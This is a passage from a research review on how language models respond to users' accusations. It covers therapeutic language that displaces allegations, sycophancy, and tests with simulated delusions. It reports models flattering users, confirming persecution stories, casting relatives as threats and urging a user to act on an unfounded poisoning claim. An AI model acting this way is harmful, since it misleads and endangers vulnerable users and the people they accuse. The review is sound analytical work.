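When the employer is the wrongdoer, a model might judge the accuser differently depending on how well institutions work where the accuser lives. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested whether models learn such differences from language. The idea is that people who live with corrupt officials or unreliable courts write about rules differently, so a model might judge a bribe more leniently when answering in Bengali than in Danish.

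Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the acceptability of various decisions from 1 to 5 in nine languages. In one story, an employee discovers that the company is faking its accounts, harming customers and investors, and reports it to an outside authority. In the version where the institution has explicitly failed, managers tell the employee to stay quiet or lose their job, and colleagues who reported similar problems were dismissed. In the ambiguous version, managers advise caution, and earlier reports sometimes led to corrective action and sometimes harmed the person who made them.

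Powdthavee expected ratings to vary more between languages when the story was ambiguous. They did on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086). Ratings of ambiguous stories did vary significantly more than ratings of stories about private matters, such as lying to a friend. The variation between languages correlated with the quality of institutions only when Chinese was excluded, and Powdthavee decided to exclude it after seeing the results.

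The language of the prompt made little difference to the models' ratings of how acceptable it was to report falsified accounts. The standard deviation of the nine languages' average ratings was 0.14 points in the ambiguous version of that story and 0.10 in the explicit one, compared with 0.34 for a story about paying off a traffic officer. Powdthavee names whistleblowing as one of the subjects with the strongest pattern, with Danish and Japanese answers less accepting than Hindi and Bengali ones, but the three ambiguous whistleblowing stories ranked only tenth to twelfth out of fifteen for variation between languages.

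Powdthavee suggests that post-training suppresses differences between languages when a story openly describes an institution's failure. But the explicit versions also contain more decisive facts, such as the threat of dismissal, which leave less room for disagreement in any language. The study measured only the models' answers, so it can't show whether post-training suppressed the differences or the clearer story reduced them. A probe like Wu and Shi's would be one way to try to find out. The ratings also cover only the decision to report. A model could fully approve of that decision and still describe the falsified accounts as "accounting discrepancies" when the employee asks for help with the report.

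## Supportive replies and therapeutic language

An assistant can talk about a user's feelings without downgrading what the user alleged. Therapeutic language, which names emotions, validates them and suggests ways to cope, may replace an accusation or accompany it. One way to check is to cross out the therapeutic sentences and read what is left. Suppose a tenant writes that the landlord has kept the deposit for no reason. If the whole reply is "That sounds so stressful. Your frustration makes sense. Be gentle with yourself this week", nothing is left. If the reply also includes "Ask your landlord in writing why they kept the deposit", that sentence remains, and it still mentions the landlord and the act.

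The mediators Merry observed used therapeutic language to turn legal complaints into personal ones. Researchers have recently measured how models use this language, but mostly in replies to people who were sad, anxious or insulted, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models respond to allegations.

### More reassurance, fewer questions

Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave two scripted conversations to 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the companion app Replika. In one script, the user was caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents. In the other, the user described depression and social anxiety, and then suicidal thoughts. The user's five or six messages stayed the same regardless of the answers. Two members of the research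 team recorded what each answer did.

The first two columns of figures show the average count per participant. The last two show those averages divided by the average word count, which was 392 for therapists and 1,415 for chatbots.

| What the answers did | Therapists | Chatbots | Therapists, per 1,000 words | Chatbots, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for details | 6.6 | 3.4 | 16.8 | 2.4 |
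| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Reassured the user | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Affirmed something the user did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Expressed sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Named the user's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 |

The chatbots offered more reassurance, affirmation and suggestions than the therapists did, and asked for details about half as often. These four differences were statistically significant, but those for sympathy and naming emotions were not. The chatbots also wrote 3.6 times as many words. Per word, reassurance is the only item in the table that they used more than the therapists. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that chatbots dwell on feelings more than therapists do. Its clearest result is that the chatbots asked for details only about a seventh as often per word. The chatbots date from May 2024, and newer ones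 may ask more.

Therapists ask questions partly so that clients can reach their own conclusions. When someone reports wrongdoing, the answers also establish what the person is alleging and what anyone can do about it. An employee who says a manager altered their timesheets may know which weeks were changed, who else can edit the records, and whether a colleague has the same problem. An assistant that doesn't ask about these details has to guess or give a vague reply.

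The therapists noticed both faults in the chatbots' answers. One found ChatGPT's advice to do something relaxing so generic that it felt dismissive. The same therapist objected when the companion chatbot Pi called it unfortunate that the user's girlfriend had "reacted with anger and threats", because the chatbot had too little information to judge her. A chatbot that asks too few questions can therefore upgrade an allegation as well as downgrade it.

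The kind of question matters too. "How did that make you feel?" and "Which weeks did he change?" are both requests for detail, but only the second helps establish what the manager did. An assistant could ask as many questions as the therapists did and still steer the whole conversation towards feelings.

Therapists' standards are also an awkward fit for judging advice. An employee who asks how to recover missing pay needs "action items", which one therapist thought a good counsellor shouldn't give clients. The therapists did make an exception for danger, and criticised the chatbots for becoming hesitant once the user mentioned suicide.

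### Advice to people facing abuse

If models tended to replace wrongs with feelings, one would expect them to recommend rest and distance more often than people do. Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, found the reverse for verbal harassment. They chose six abusive comments from a collection of real social media posts. Three were mild, such as "You are an idiot", and three severe, such as "You deserve to die". They then collected 3,652 replies to people who had received one of these comments:

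- 604 from members of the public, who imagined advising a friend
- 648 from 216 mental health professionals, who imagined advising a patient
- 2,400 from four models released in 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Pixtral 12B

GPT-4o listed every coping strategy in each reply, and keyword rules sorted the strategies into active ones, such as confronting or reporting the harasser, and avoidant ones, such as ignoring or blocking the harasser. Active strategies made up 65% of the models' suggestions, 44% of the professionals' and 26% of the public's.

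The models' replies were also the most comforting. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-4o rated them 5.92 for emotional validation and 6.82 for encouraging action, while the professionals' replies scored 2.44 and 2.74. GPT-4o was grading its own replies among others, but 431 new participants who read a sample of the replies also rated GPT-4o's above the human ones on both qualities. A reply can evidently offer both comfort and practical advice, at least when the writer has plenty of space.

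Part of the explanation is that the models suggested more strategies, averaging 5.6 per reply compared with 1.3 for the humans. About 35% of the models' strategies were avoidant, or roughly two per reply, which is more than the total number of strategies in a typical human reply. Many of the models' lists covered everything a person might do.

The "active" category is also broad enough to include turning to friends, learning new skills and answering with a joke, so a reply could score 100% without mentioning the harasser. Avoidance does not always play down the abuse, either. Ignoring a stranger who writes "Get lost" may be the best response, and a person can block someone because they take the abuse seriously.

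A reply can also recommend action after softening the wrong. In one published example, GPT-4o answered a person who had received a severe comment, a category that consisted entirely of death wishes and a call to suicide. It referred to "this negativity online" and drafted a response to the sender that ended by "Wishing you kindness and understanding". It then suggested reporting and blocking the sender "if you feel unsafe". The milder wording isn't unique to models, since a professional's reply in the same set of examples also referred to a "negative opinion or comment", though it recommended reporting without that condition.

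The experiment is good evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which models console people and do nothing more, but weaker evidence about allegations that somebody could dispute. The full abusive comment was visible, so nobody had to decide whether to believe the user, and the participants who rated the replies imagined that a stranger had sent it. An employee who accuses a manager knows the person accused and usually can't show the misconduct in full. The experiment also didn't involve any institutions.

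### Comfort and agreement are separate

The most direct evidence on whether comfort replaces blame in models' replies comes from Chi, Ganesan and colleagues' *What Users Cannot See* (2026). They took 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice, and had GPT-5.6 Luna answer each post three times: with no special instruction, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 scored the replies on nine behaviours, which fell into three groups.

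- **Soothe:** validating emotions, calming the user and affirming their worth.
- **Reframe:** offering another interpretation, explaining some psychology, or contradicting the user's judgment of blame.
- **Endorse:** agreeing with the user's judgment of blame, stating an uncertain motive or outcome as fact, or raising the emotional temperature.

Across 8,930 replies, the correlation between Soothe and Endorse was 0.04, so how comforting a reply was told readers almost nothing about whether it agreed with the user about who was at fault. If comfort regularly replaced blame, the correlation should have been clearly negative.

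Soothe correlated with Reframe at 0.31, and some reframing closely resembles a downgrade. The scoring guide's examples include "sometimes people react defensively when they're stressed", which excuses someone outside the conversation, and "The policy itself is fairly standard", which defends an institution. These examples illustrate what the judges were to look for, and GPT-5.6 didn't necessarily write anything like them. Reframing also includes telling users who blame themselves that they did nothing wrong. This is comforting in itself, so it may account for some of the correlation.

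The two roles changed the replies in different ways. The table gives the change from the replies with no special instruction, in standard deviations.

| Role | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Licensed therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The friend and therapist roles both made GPT-5.6 more comforting, but only the therapist role made it agree less. In the therapist role, it was 13 percentage points less likely than in the friend role to state an uncertain motive or outcome as fact, and 7 points less likely to agree about blame. The first change may be an improvement, because a statement like "They clearly don't respect you", an example from the guide, goes beyond what a stranger can know, so leaving it out is warranted softening. The second is more worrying, because it could include replies that no longer call unfair treatment unfair.

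Nobody checked which users had good grounds for blaming someone, so we can't tell how much of the 7 points reflects downgrading and how much reflects sensible caution. Chi and colleagues mainly treat endorsement as a risk because it may entrench a distressed person's view of events, but they accept that moral agreement can help someone who was treated unfairly. Their judges also recorded whether each user mainly blamed themselves, another person or an institution. These data could show whether GPT-5.6 contradicts users more often when they blame an institution, although the posts aren't matched pairs.

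People who vented received 0.31 standard deviations more endorsement than people who asked for advice. The difference was similar when Chi and colleagues matched posts on features such as length and negative emotion. GPT-5.6 may therefore endorse an employee who rages about the manager more than one who calmly asks what to do, even though the second employee would benefit more from being told clearly that the manager broke a rule.

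### When sympathy supplies a different cause

A reply can be warm and detailed but still misstate why the user is distressed. Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAlssionate Other*, added one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White", to the start of social media posts about distress or suicidal thoughts. The original posts didn't mention these identities or link them to the distress. Six models answered each version, and another model checked whether the answers presented the identity as a cause of the distress.

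In one case, a writer was worried about rent. With "I'm White" added to the message, the model wrote of "financial worries"; with "I'm an immigrant" added, it wrote a nearly identical sentence that mentioned "your immigration status" instead. In another case, a woman feared her husband's reaction to her state of mind. When she disclosed that she was bisexual, the model attributed her shame to her bisexuality.

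Overall, the six models rarely blamed a writer's identity. When replying to posts about distress without suicidal language, they blamed a marginalised identity in 5.8% of replies and a majority identity in 0.3%. In the two sets of posts about suicide and self-harm, the figures for marginalised identities were 1.9% and 3.6%. But the rates varied greatly. Phi-4-mini almost never made the mistake, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash made it in 34% of its replies to self-harm posts whose writers said they were immigrants.

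In the cases that Goel and colleagues describe, the writers had not accused anyone, so the models replaced a circumstance rather than a culprit. The same substitution would matter more in a complaint. If the employee with the timesheets mentioned being an immigrant, a model could replace any mention of the manager with a sympathetic paragraph about the strain of immigration. The paragraph might even be true of the employee's life in general, which would make the omission harder to notice.

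Misplaced cheerfulness can also keep a reply from addressing the problem. *Incongruent Positivity* (Almajed and ALdayel, 2026) compared the top-ranked human replies to 745 Reddit posts with replies by Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Annotators looked for dismissive replies, such as "Stop overthinking, try taking a deep breath and move on", and replies that minimised a problem with generic advice, such as drinking more water.

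| Forums | Dismissive, human | Dismissive, model | Minimising, human | Minimising, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief and stress | 7.0% | 15.4% | 26.8% | 33.0% |
| Advice and relationships | 11.9% | 3.5% | 56.8% | 19.4% |

The model did worse than people on grief and stress but much better on ordinary advice, the category where a question about missing pay would normally be posted. The advice comparison is more dependable because the annotators agreed closely on those posts and only modestly on the others. However, Reddit's favourite answers may be easy to beat. Minimising a problem also differs from downgrading an allegation, since "Everyone's boss does that, just move on" minimises the wrong but still attributes it to the boss.

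### Where the habit could come from

The most familiar possible cause in training is that human raters reward warmth. In the study by Bergner and colleagues, 68% of participants preferred GPT-4o's replies to harassment over those of a professional or a member of the public, rising to 81% for the severe comments. But many explained that they valued its practical steps as well as its validation and calm tone. Raters like these would probably mark down a reply that offered only comfort.

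Raters may not notice how a reply treats the user's accusation. Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults to judge a sample of the replies. By majority vote, the adults identified only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two raters with counselling training had both found. They also considered the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A reward model built from such ratings would learn little about whether replies should keep a user's accusation, so whether they do could depend on other habits from training. Replacing the public with counsellors wouldn't fully solve this, because the trained raters didn't agree especially well about endorsement.

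Formal measures of empathy can also leave out whether a reply addresses an accusation. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people comforted a model that played someone in trouble, such as a worker who had lost a promotion. They scored higher for inviting the speaker to say more, validating emotions and showing understanding, and lower for giving unsolicited advice, talking about themselves and dismissing emotions. None of these six measures covers accusations. If the worker had said that the manager gave the job to a nephew, "You sound hurt and undervalued. What has been the hardest part?" could have scored well without mentioning what the manager did.

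Researchers have tested only parts of this explanation. They have shown that people prefer warm replies, and the warmth-training experiment described earlier showed that making models warmer increases their factual errors. They haven't trained a model on ratings that reward warmth and then counted how many allegations it recasts as feelings or disputes.

Almajed and ALdayel tested the imitation of emotional replies more directly. They trained two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, on 1,047 exchanges in which the supporter reacted with strong emotion, and separately on 1,047 in which the supporter showed little or none. After training on the emotional replies, 62.1% of Mistral's answers to advice posts were labelled by an automatic classifier as minimising the problem. After training on the unemotional ones, 58.4% had none of the faults the classifier checked for. So examples of emotional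 support can teach a model to give bland reassurance. However, the classifier made many mistakes, and the study measured minimising in general, not whether answers dropped an accusation.

Written rules are a third possible cause. OpenAI asks for a warm, empathetic style in its Model Spec, and Anthropic rejects "empty validation" in its constitution. Neither instruction calls for restating an accusation as a feeling. Such rules would cause a downgrade only if a model misapplied them, for instance by treating empathy as a substitute for an answer, or by extending the constitution's request for neutral terms on political subjects to a dispute about wages.

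Experiments show that prompts can have effects of this size and kind. Telling GPT-5.6 to be a therapist reduced its agreement with users. Goel and colleagues gave their six models a protocol, written with a clinician, for acknowledging a disclosure and assessing danger. Replies that blamed the user's identity fell to 0.3% in one set of posts and 0.8% in another. The models also became less likely to mention the identity at all, so the protocol may have removed some relevant remarks along with the unfounded ones. Both experiments tested instructions given at the time of the conversation. No one has tested whether training on a developer's rules has the same effect, or whether a rule about political neutrality carries over to personal complaints.

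Safety training for users in distress is the most publicized explanation, but it has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026) announced a new default tone for ChatGPT and admitted that the previous version could be "overbearing", with "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". The company said it was cutting back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, some users had felt "infantilized" when they only wanted information, and some had cancelled their subscriptions.

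OpenAI illustrated the change with a user who asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. The old version began by telling the user that they weren't broken, though the user hadn't suggested they were. It then answered the question at length, so the therapeutic opening was irritating but didn't replace the answer. The new version still began by reassuring the user that people who struggle to date there usually have nothing wrong with them. Neither reply involved an accusation, and the announcement doesn't show that the update made ChatGPT any better at keeping accusations intact in its replies.

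OpenAI also did not explain where the tone had come from. Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, connected it to safeguards that OpenAI appeared to have adopted while facing lawsuits over users' mental health, some involving suicide. This is plausible, but it is a journalist's inference. Developers have good reason to train models to notice distress, and when a user is suicidal or has delusions, a reply about the user's state may be the right one. But a model may learn to respond this way to any sign of distress. If so, adding "I haven't slept properly in weeks" to the timesheet message should make the reply less likely to mention the manager. No published experiment has tested this.

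### A reply that does both

The employee with the altered timesheets works about fifty hours a week, has payslips that show forty, and wants the missing pay. An assistant could answer:

> Anyone would be angry to work fifty hours and get a payslip for forty. You say your manager is changing your timesheets so that the company can avoid paying you overtime. If that's what is happening and you qualify for overtime, it breaks wage law and the company owes you the missing pay. It would help to list the hours you worked each week, as far back as you can, and keep the list with your payslips somewhere your employer can't reach. You could then ask the company in writing for the unpaid hours and, if it refuses, file a complaint with the labor department. Some employers punish people who complain, so it would also help to keep copies of what you send and note any change in how they treat you. Can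 you see who edited the timesheets? Have you ever signed anything that lets the company change your hours?

The reply would still mention the manager and the company, the altered hours, the employee who lost money, the law and the missing pay if its first sentence were removed. That sentence mentions anger and gives the missing hours as the reason. It doesn't tell the employee that they feel exhausted or unappreciated, which they never mentioned. "You say" and "if" mark what the assistant can't confirm, including the manager's purpose, without suggesting that the employee has misremembered or misunderstood.

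The questions come last so that the employee gets usable advice even if they don't reply. Either answer could change that advice. For instance, if the employee signed an authorisation, the assistant would need to ask whether the changes matched the hours they worked.

Someone who only wants to vent needs much less. If a user writes, "He changed my timesheets again", an assistant might answer, "Again? That's infuriating. You worked those hours, and he shouldn't be taking them off your timesheet." The assistant only sympathizes in the first two sentences, but in the last it still says the manager is doing something wrong.

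## The opposite error: models that endorse or enlarge accusations

An assistant that tells the employee "he shouldn't be taking them off your timesheet" relies on the employee's word. If the employee has misread the payslips, the assistant has accused the manager of something that never happened. A model that habitually agrees with its users will endorse many accusations like this and may add new ones. Sycophancy is a reason to expect that habit, although the best-known study of it measured agreement with something other than accusations.

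### Approving of what the user did

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. A model can do this while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they didn't, which may be what they hoped to hear.

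The journal *Science* published the study in 2026. Its headline result is that eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 2025 preprint, whose figures differ slightly, describes three sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with a reply from Reddit or a professional columnist
- 2,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole in which the top comment found the writer at fault
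- more than 6,000 statements about something harmful or irresponsible that the writer did or planned to do

In the requests for advice, people endorsed 39% of the writers' actions. The models endorsed about 86%, if the reported difference of 47 is in percentage points, as it appears to be. The models also cleared the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful or irresponsible actions.

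The rate for advice counts only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved, which for a typical model meant 885 of the 3,027. The pattern held when Cheng and colleagues also counted implicit approval. For the Reddit posts, the models had to give only a verdict, which isn't how an assistant normally replies.

Two experiments then measured the effect on people. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit users that they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how people's ratings differed when the model took their side.

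| Rating | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the reply | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People described the agreeable model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so they don't seem to have noticed that it was taking sides.

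Neither experiment included a neutral model, so some of the difference may come from the critical model making people less sure of themselves. Nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, so a participant who became more confident of being right may have been correct.

### Agreeing about somebody else

A model can approve of the user's conduct without accepting the user's accusation against someone else. Suppose the employee shouts at the manager about the missing pay, then asks an assistant whether that was wrong. The reply "You were under a lot of stress, so of course you shouted" excuses the shouting but doesn't mention the missing pay. A model could also accept the accusation while criticising the employee, as in "Shouting won't help, but he had no right to change your hours."

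A model that approves of the user can even downgrade an allegation. When it clears a writer whom Reddit users judged to be at fault, it may be dismissing an absent person's grievance. The manager could ask an assistant, "My employee says I'm cheating them out of overtime, but I only tidy up the timesheets. Am I in the wrong?" A sycophantic model would side with the manager. Sycophancy can thus lead a model to believe an accuser or protect the accused, depending on who is asking.

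Cheng and colleagues also found that the agreeable model mentioned the other person less often than the critical one did. A model that enlarged accusations would presumably mention that person more. Their measure of willingness to repair a conflict suits people who are at fault, because it covers apologising, making amends and changing something about oneself. An employee who lost pay to falsified records has no reason to do any of these, so a reply that made them less willing to apologise might be a good one.

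*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) classifies sycophancy by whether the model is agreeing with a user's claims about the world, judgments of other people or beliefs about themselves. It doesn't count text written on the user's behalf as endorsement, so an assistant can draft the employee's complaint without vouching for it. The category for judgments of others covers agreement that ignores "complexity, tradeoffs, or alternative perspectives". Applied mechanically, this would fault an assistant for saying plainly that cutting someone's hours to avoid overtime is illegal. Whether the agreement is sycophantic depends on the evidence for the accusation, and a reply can be accurate without presenting the manager's side.

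### Accusations in real conversations

The best source of direct evidence that a model endorses accusations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations and summarised the patterns. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't reflect their values.

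Two of the patterns involve accusations. In one, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, typically over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". It treated technical glitches, coincidences and workplace interactions as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against the user. In the other, it called users' partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told the users to leave or block them.

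The beliefs at risk were most often about what another person thought or intended, such as the employee's claim about the manager's purpose. Claude rarely made up facts. More often, it either confirmed what the user already believed or expressed certainty about something it couldn't know.

Such conversations were rare. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and some of those involved grandiose beliefs but no accusation. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and some users went on to confront supposed conspirators or end relationships. Even at a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk.

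About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three problems. That figure includes conversations in which people had Claude write their romantic messages, so it isn't the rate at which Claude condemned partners.

It also doesn't show how often a condemnation was wrong. The models that classified the conversations had only the user's account, and calling a partner "abusive" could count as a problem because the user had left the moral judgment to the chatbot, whether or not the partner was abusive. Other users in the same data described domestic violence and strangulation. "Abusive" may have been the right word in those cases, and avoiding it could have downgraded the allegation. A model's choice of word may also depend on the partner's gender, as the studies of blame verdicts suggest.

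Conversations that distorted users' beliefs tended to get worse as they went on. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that this can happen even to a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. An invented example shows how. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10% chance that colleagues are plotting against them, which is odds of 1 to 9. They describe five incidents to a chatbot, which agrees each time that the incident looks suspicious. If the employee assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when there is a plot, each reply doubles the odds:

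(1/9) × 2⁵ = 32/9, or a probability of about 78%.

But if the chatbot would have agreed anyway, its replies contain no information, and the probability should still be 10%. Restricting the chatbot to true statements doesn't remove the problem, because it can choose the truths that favour the user's belief. Warning users about sycophancy makes severe spirals less common in the model but doesn't prevent them.

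Sharma, McCain and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations that posed a moderate or severe risk to the user got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. Users who acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave lower ratings, presumably because they could see that something had gone wrong. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show that users would have disliked a more careful reply.

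### Tests with simulated delusions

Researchers have invented users with false beliefs to test how models respond, so they know the beliefs are false. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, created Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. One of the researchers played Lee in a long conversation with an earlier version of ChatGPT. The team then gave five models none, some or all of that conversation, followed by messages such as one describing a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication. People who didn't know which model wrote each reply scored it from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting help.

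| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

A longer conversation history widened the difference. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with the full conversation. GPT-5.2's fell from 0.33 to 0.04 once it had part of the conversation, because it treated what Lee had said as a sign that he needed help. Each model answered each message only once, apart from a few repeats, which gave mostly consistent answers. All five models are now old.

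Lee's central delusion doesn't accuse anybody, but Gemini added an accusation. When Lee wanted to write to his family about the simulation, Gemini advised against it, warning that they might medicate him or "lock him down to preserve the script's continuity". This portrayed relatives who would have been worried about him as a threat. It is a more serious error than agreeing with a weak complaint, because Lee's request hadn't accused them of anything.

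*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with and without delusions. It based 30 fictional people on real reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions, and another model played each of them over 16 turns. Each person was equally distressed in both versions of the conversation but had a delusion in only one, such as a belief that God had given them a mission.

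GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the fictional users' delusions in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. One of these users, a former teacher who believed that God was working through her, said that her mother's care team was slowly poisoning her. Qwen3-30B endorsed this unfounded allegation and encouraged the user to act on it, telling her, "If you have to fight the system, you will", and calling her a "guardian of the unseen".

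Comforting the user did not distinguish the bad replies from the good ones. Longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were correlated with fewer attempts to direct the user to help in the delusional conversations (−0.44), but with slightly more in the conversations with only distress (0.26). Training a model to challenge every user's premises could therefore protect some users while making it less useful to those whose premises are true.

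Neither study tested delusions of persecution as a separate category. *AI Psychosis* (2026) comes closer by measuring users' language about surveillance and being targeted. This language increased over time in simulated conversations with GPT, Llama and Qwen models, and fell slightly in neutral comparison conversations. But the words associated with this theme include "watched", "silenced", "banned" and "attacked", which a journalist or a stalking victim might use accurately.

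### What doubting users costs

A developer could respond to these failures by making a model more sceptical. Whether this helps depends on how many accusations are sound, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 accusations are well founded and 500 are not. A rule makes the assistant doubt 90% of the unfounded accusations and 10% of the founded ones:

- Rightly doubted: 0.90 × 500 = 450
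- Wrongly doubted: 0.10 × 9,500 = 950

The rule catches nine out of ten unfounded accusations, but about two-thirds of the users doubted under it are telling the truth. At these error rates, wrongly doubted users outnumber rightly doubted ones whenever more than 90% of accusations are sound. If only half were sound, 4,500 users would be doubted rightly and 500 wrongly.

Nobody knows the true share, and it probably varies with the type of accusation. People may be right about missing pay more often than about a colleague's secret motives. Delusions are much rarer than ordinary mistakes. According to Nicholls and colleagues, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If seven in 10,000 accusations were delusional, the same rule would flag about six of them as doubtful, along with 999 of the others.

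Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, as well as how often it occurs. In the first example, the rule prevents 450 wrongful endorsements but causes 950 wrongful doubts. It is worthwhile if a wrongful endorsement does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a wrongful doubt (950 ÷ 450). Encouraging someone to remove a sick parent from medical care could easily be that much worse than asking an employee an unnecessary question.

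The harm of doubting someone also depends on how the assistant acts on its doubt. If it asks the 950 honest users for dates and documents, most of them lose a minute and some end up with a stronger complaint. If it tells them to consider whether stress is affecting their judgment, they may not get the advice they came for. A developer can therefore reduce the harm of scepticism without making the model better at spotting false accusations.

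### Could a safeguard mistake a true report for illness?

Some reports of persecution sound like delusions but are true. An employer may be reading an employee's email, or an abusive partner may have hidden a tracker in someone's car. If newer safeguards led assistants to treat such reports as symptoms, the assistants would be shifting from the allegation to the user's feelings in an extreme way. No published study appears to show that current safeguards do this, but existing tests weren't designed to detect it.

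The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Aquilina and colleagues had four open models check, before each reply, whether the user was delusional. When they combined this check with guidance on how to respond, the average score for confirming delusions fell from 0.88 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 2. But some models were very bad at the check. The last two columns below show each model's error rates applied to the 10,000 invented accusations. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from conversations about distress and delusions, and an unfounded accusation is usually a mistake rather than a delusion.

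| Model | Ordinary messages flagged as delusional | Delusional messages missed | Rightly doubted | Wrongly doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1% | 80% | 100 | 95 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3% | 21% | 395 | 285 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11% | 16% | 420 | 1,045 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 9% | 455 | 5,890 |

One of Llama-3.1-8B's false alarms involved the same former teacher, in the version of her story without a delusion. She wanted to try sage and lavender oil for her mother and said she felt that the doctors had "given up on mama's spirit". The model classified this as a spiritual delusion and recommended gently challenging her thinking. Its reply acknowledged her concern and frustration, then asked what made her think the doctors were giving up. Aquilina and colleagues regard this as interrogating a worried daughter. The question seems reasonable to me only if the assistant is trying to find out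 what the doctors did, and this model was already treating her belief as the problem.

Detection of delusional content may become more common in deployed systems. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes a study of 19 real conversations in which chatbots affirmed paranoid or grandiose ideas and dismissed evidence against them. The researchers suggested that developers add filters to flag such conversations. A filter that has only the text to work from will have trouble with accusations. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) includes an example for its classifier that labels "I know they are monitoring my email" a persecutory delusion. The classifier is a research tool for analysing diaries, not a chatbot safeguard, but many employers do monitor email, and the sentence alone doesn't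 show whether the speaker is wrong.

Tests that contain only delusional users can't reveal this error. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) presents seven criteria, developed with clinicians, for judging replies to people with psychosis, and acknowledges that its test had no control cases. The criteria fault a reply for validating a delusion, but also for calling the user paranoid, challenging the belief, asking more about it, or giving any advice beyond a referral to professional help. These rules may be sensible for someone who is ill, but they would also rule out asking the employee with the timesheets which weeks the manager changed, or explaining how to file a wage claim.

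Experts also disagree about how a model should reply to a delusion. Nicholls and colleagues gave models credit for questioning the delusion, while Reese and colleagues counted that as a fault. A developer training a model on either standard would still need separate examples of complaints that sound unlikely but are true.

### Separating what is known, claimed and checkable

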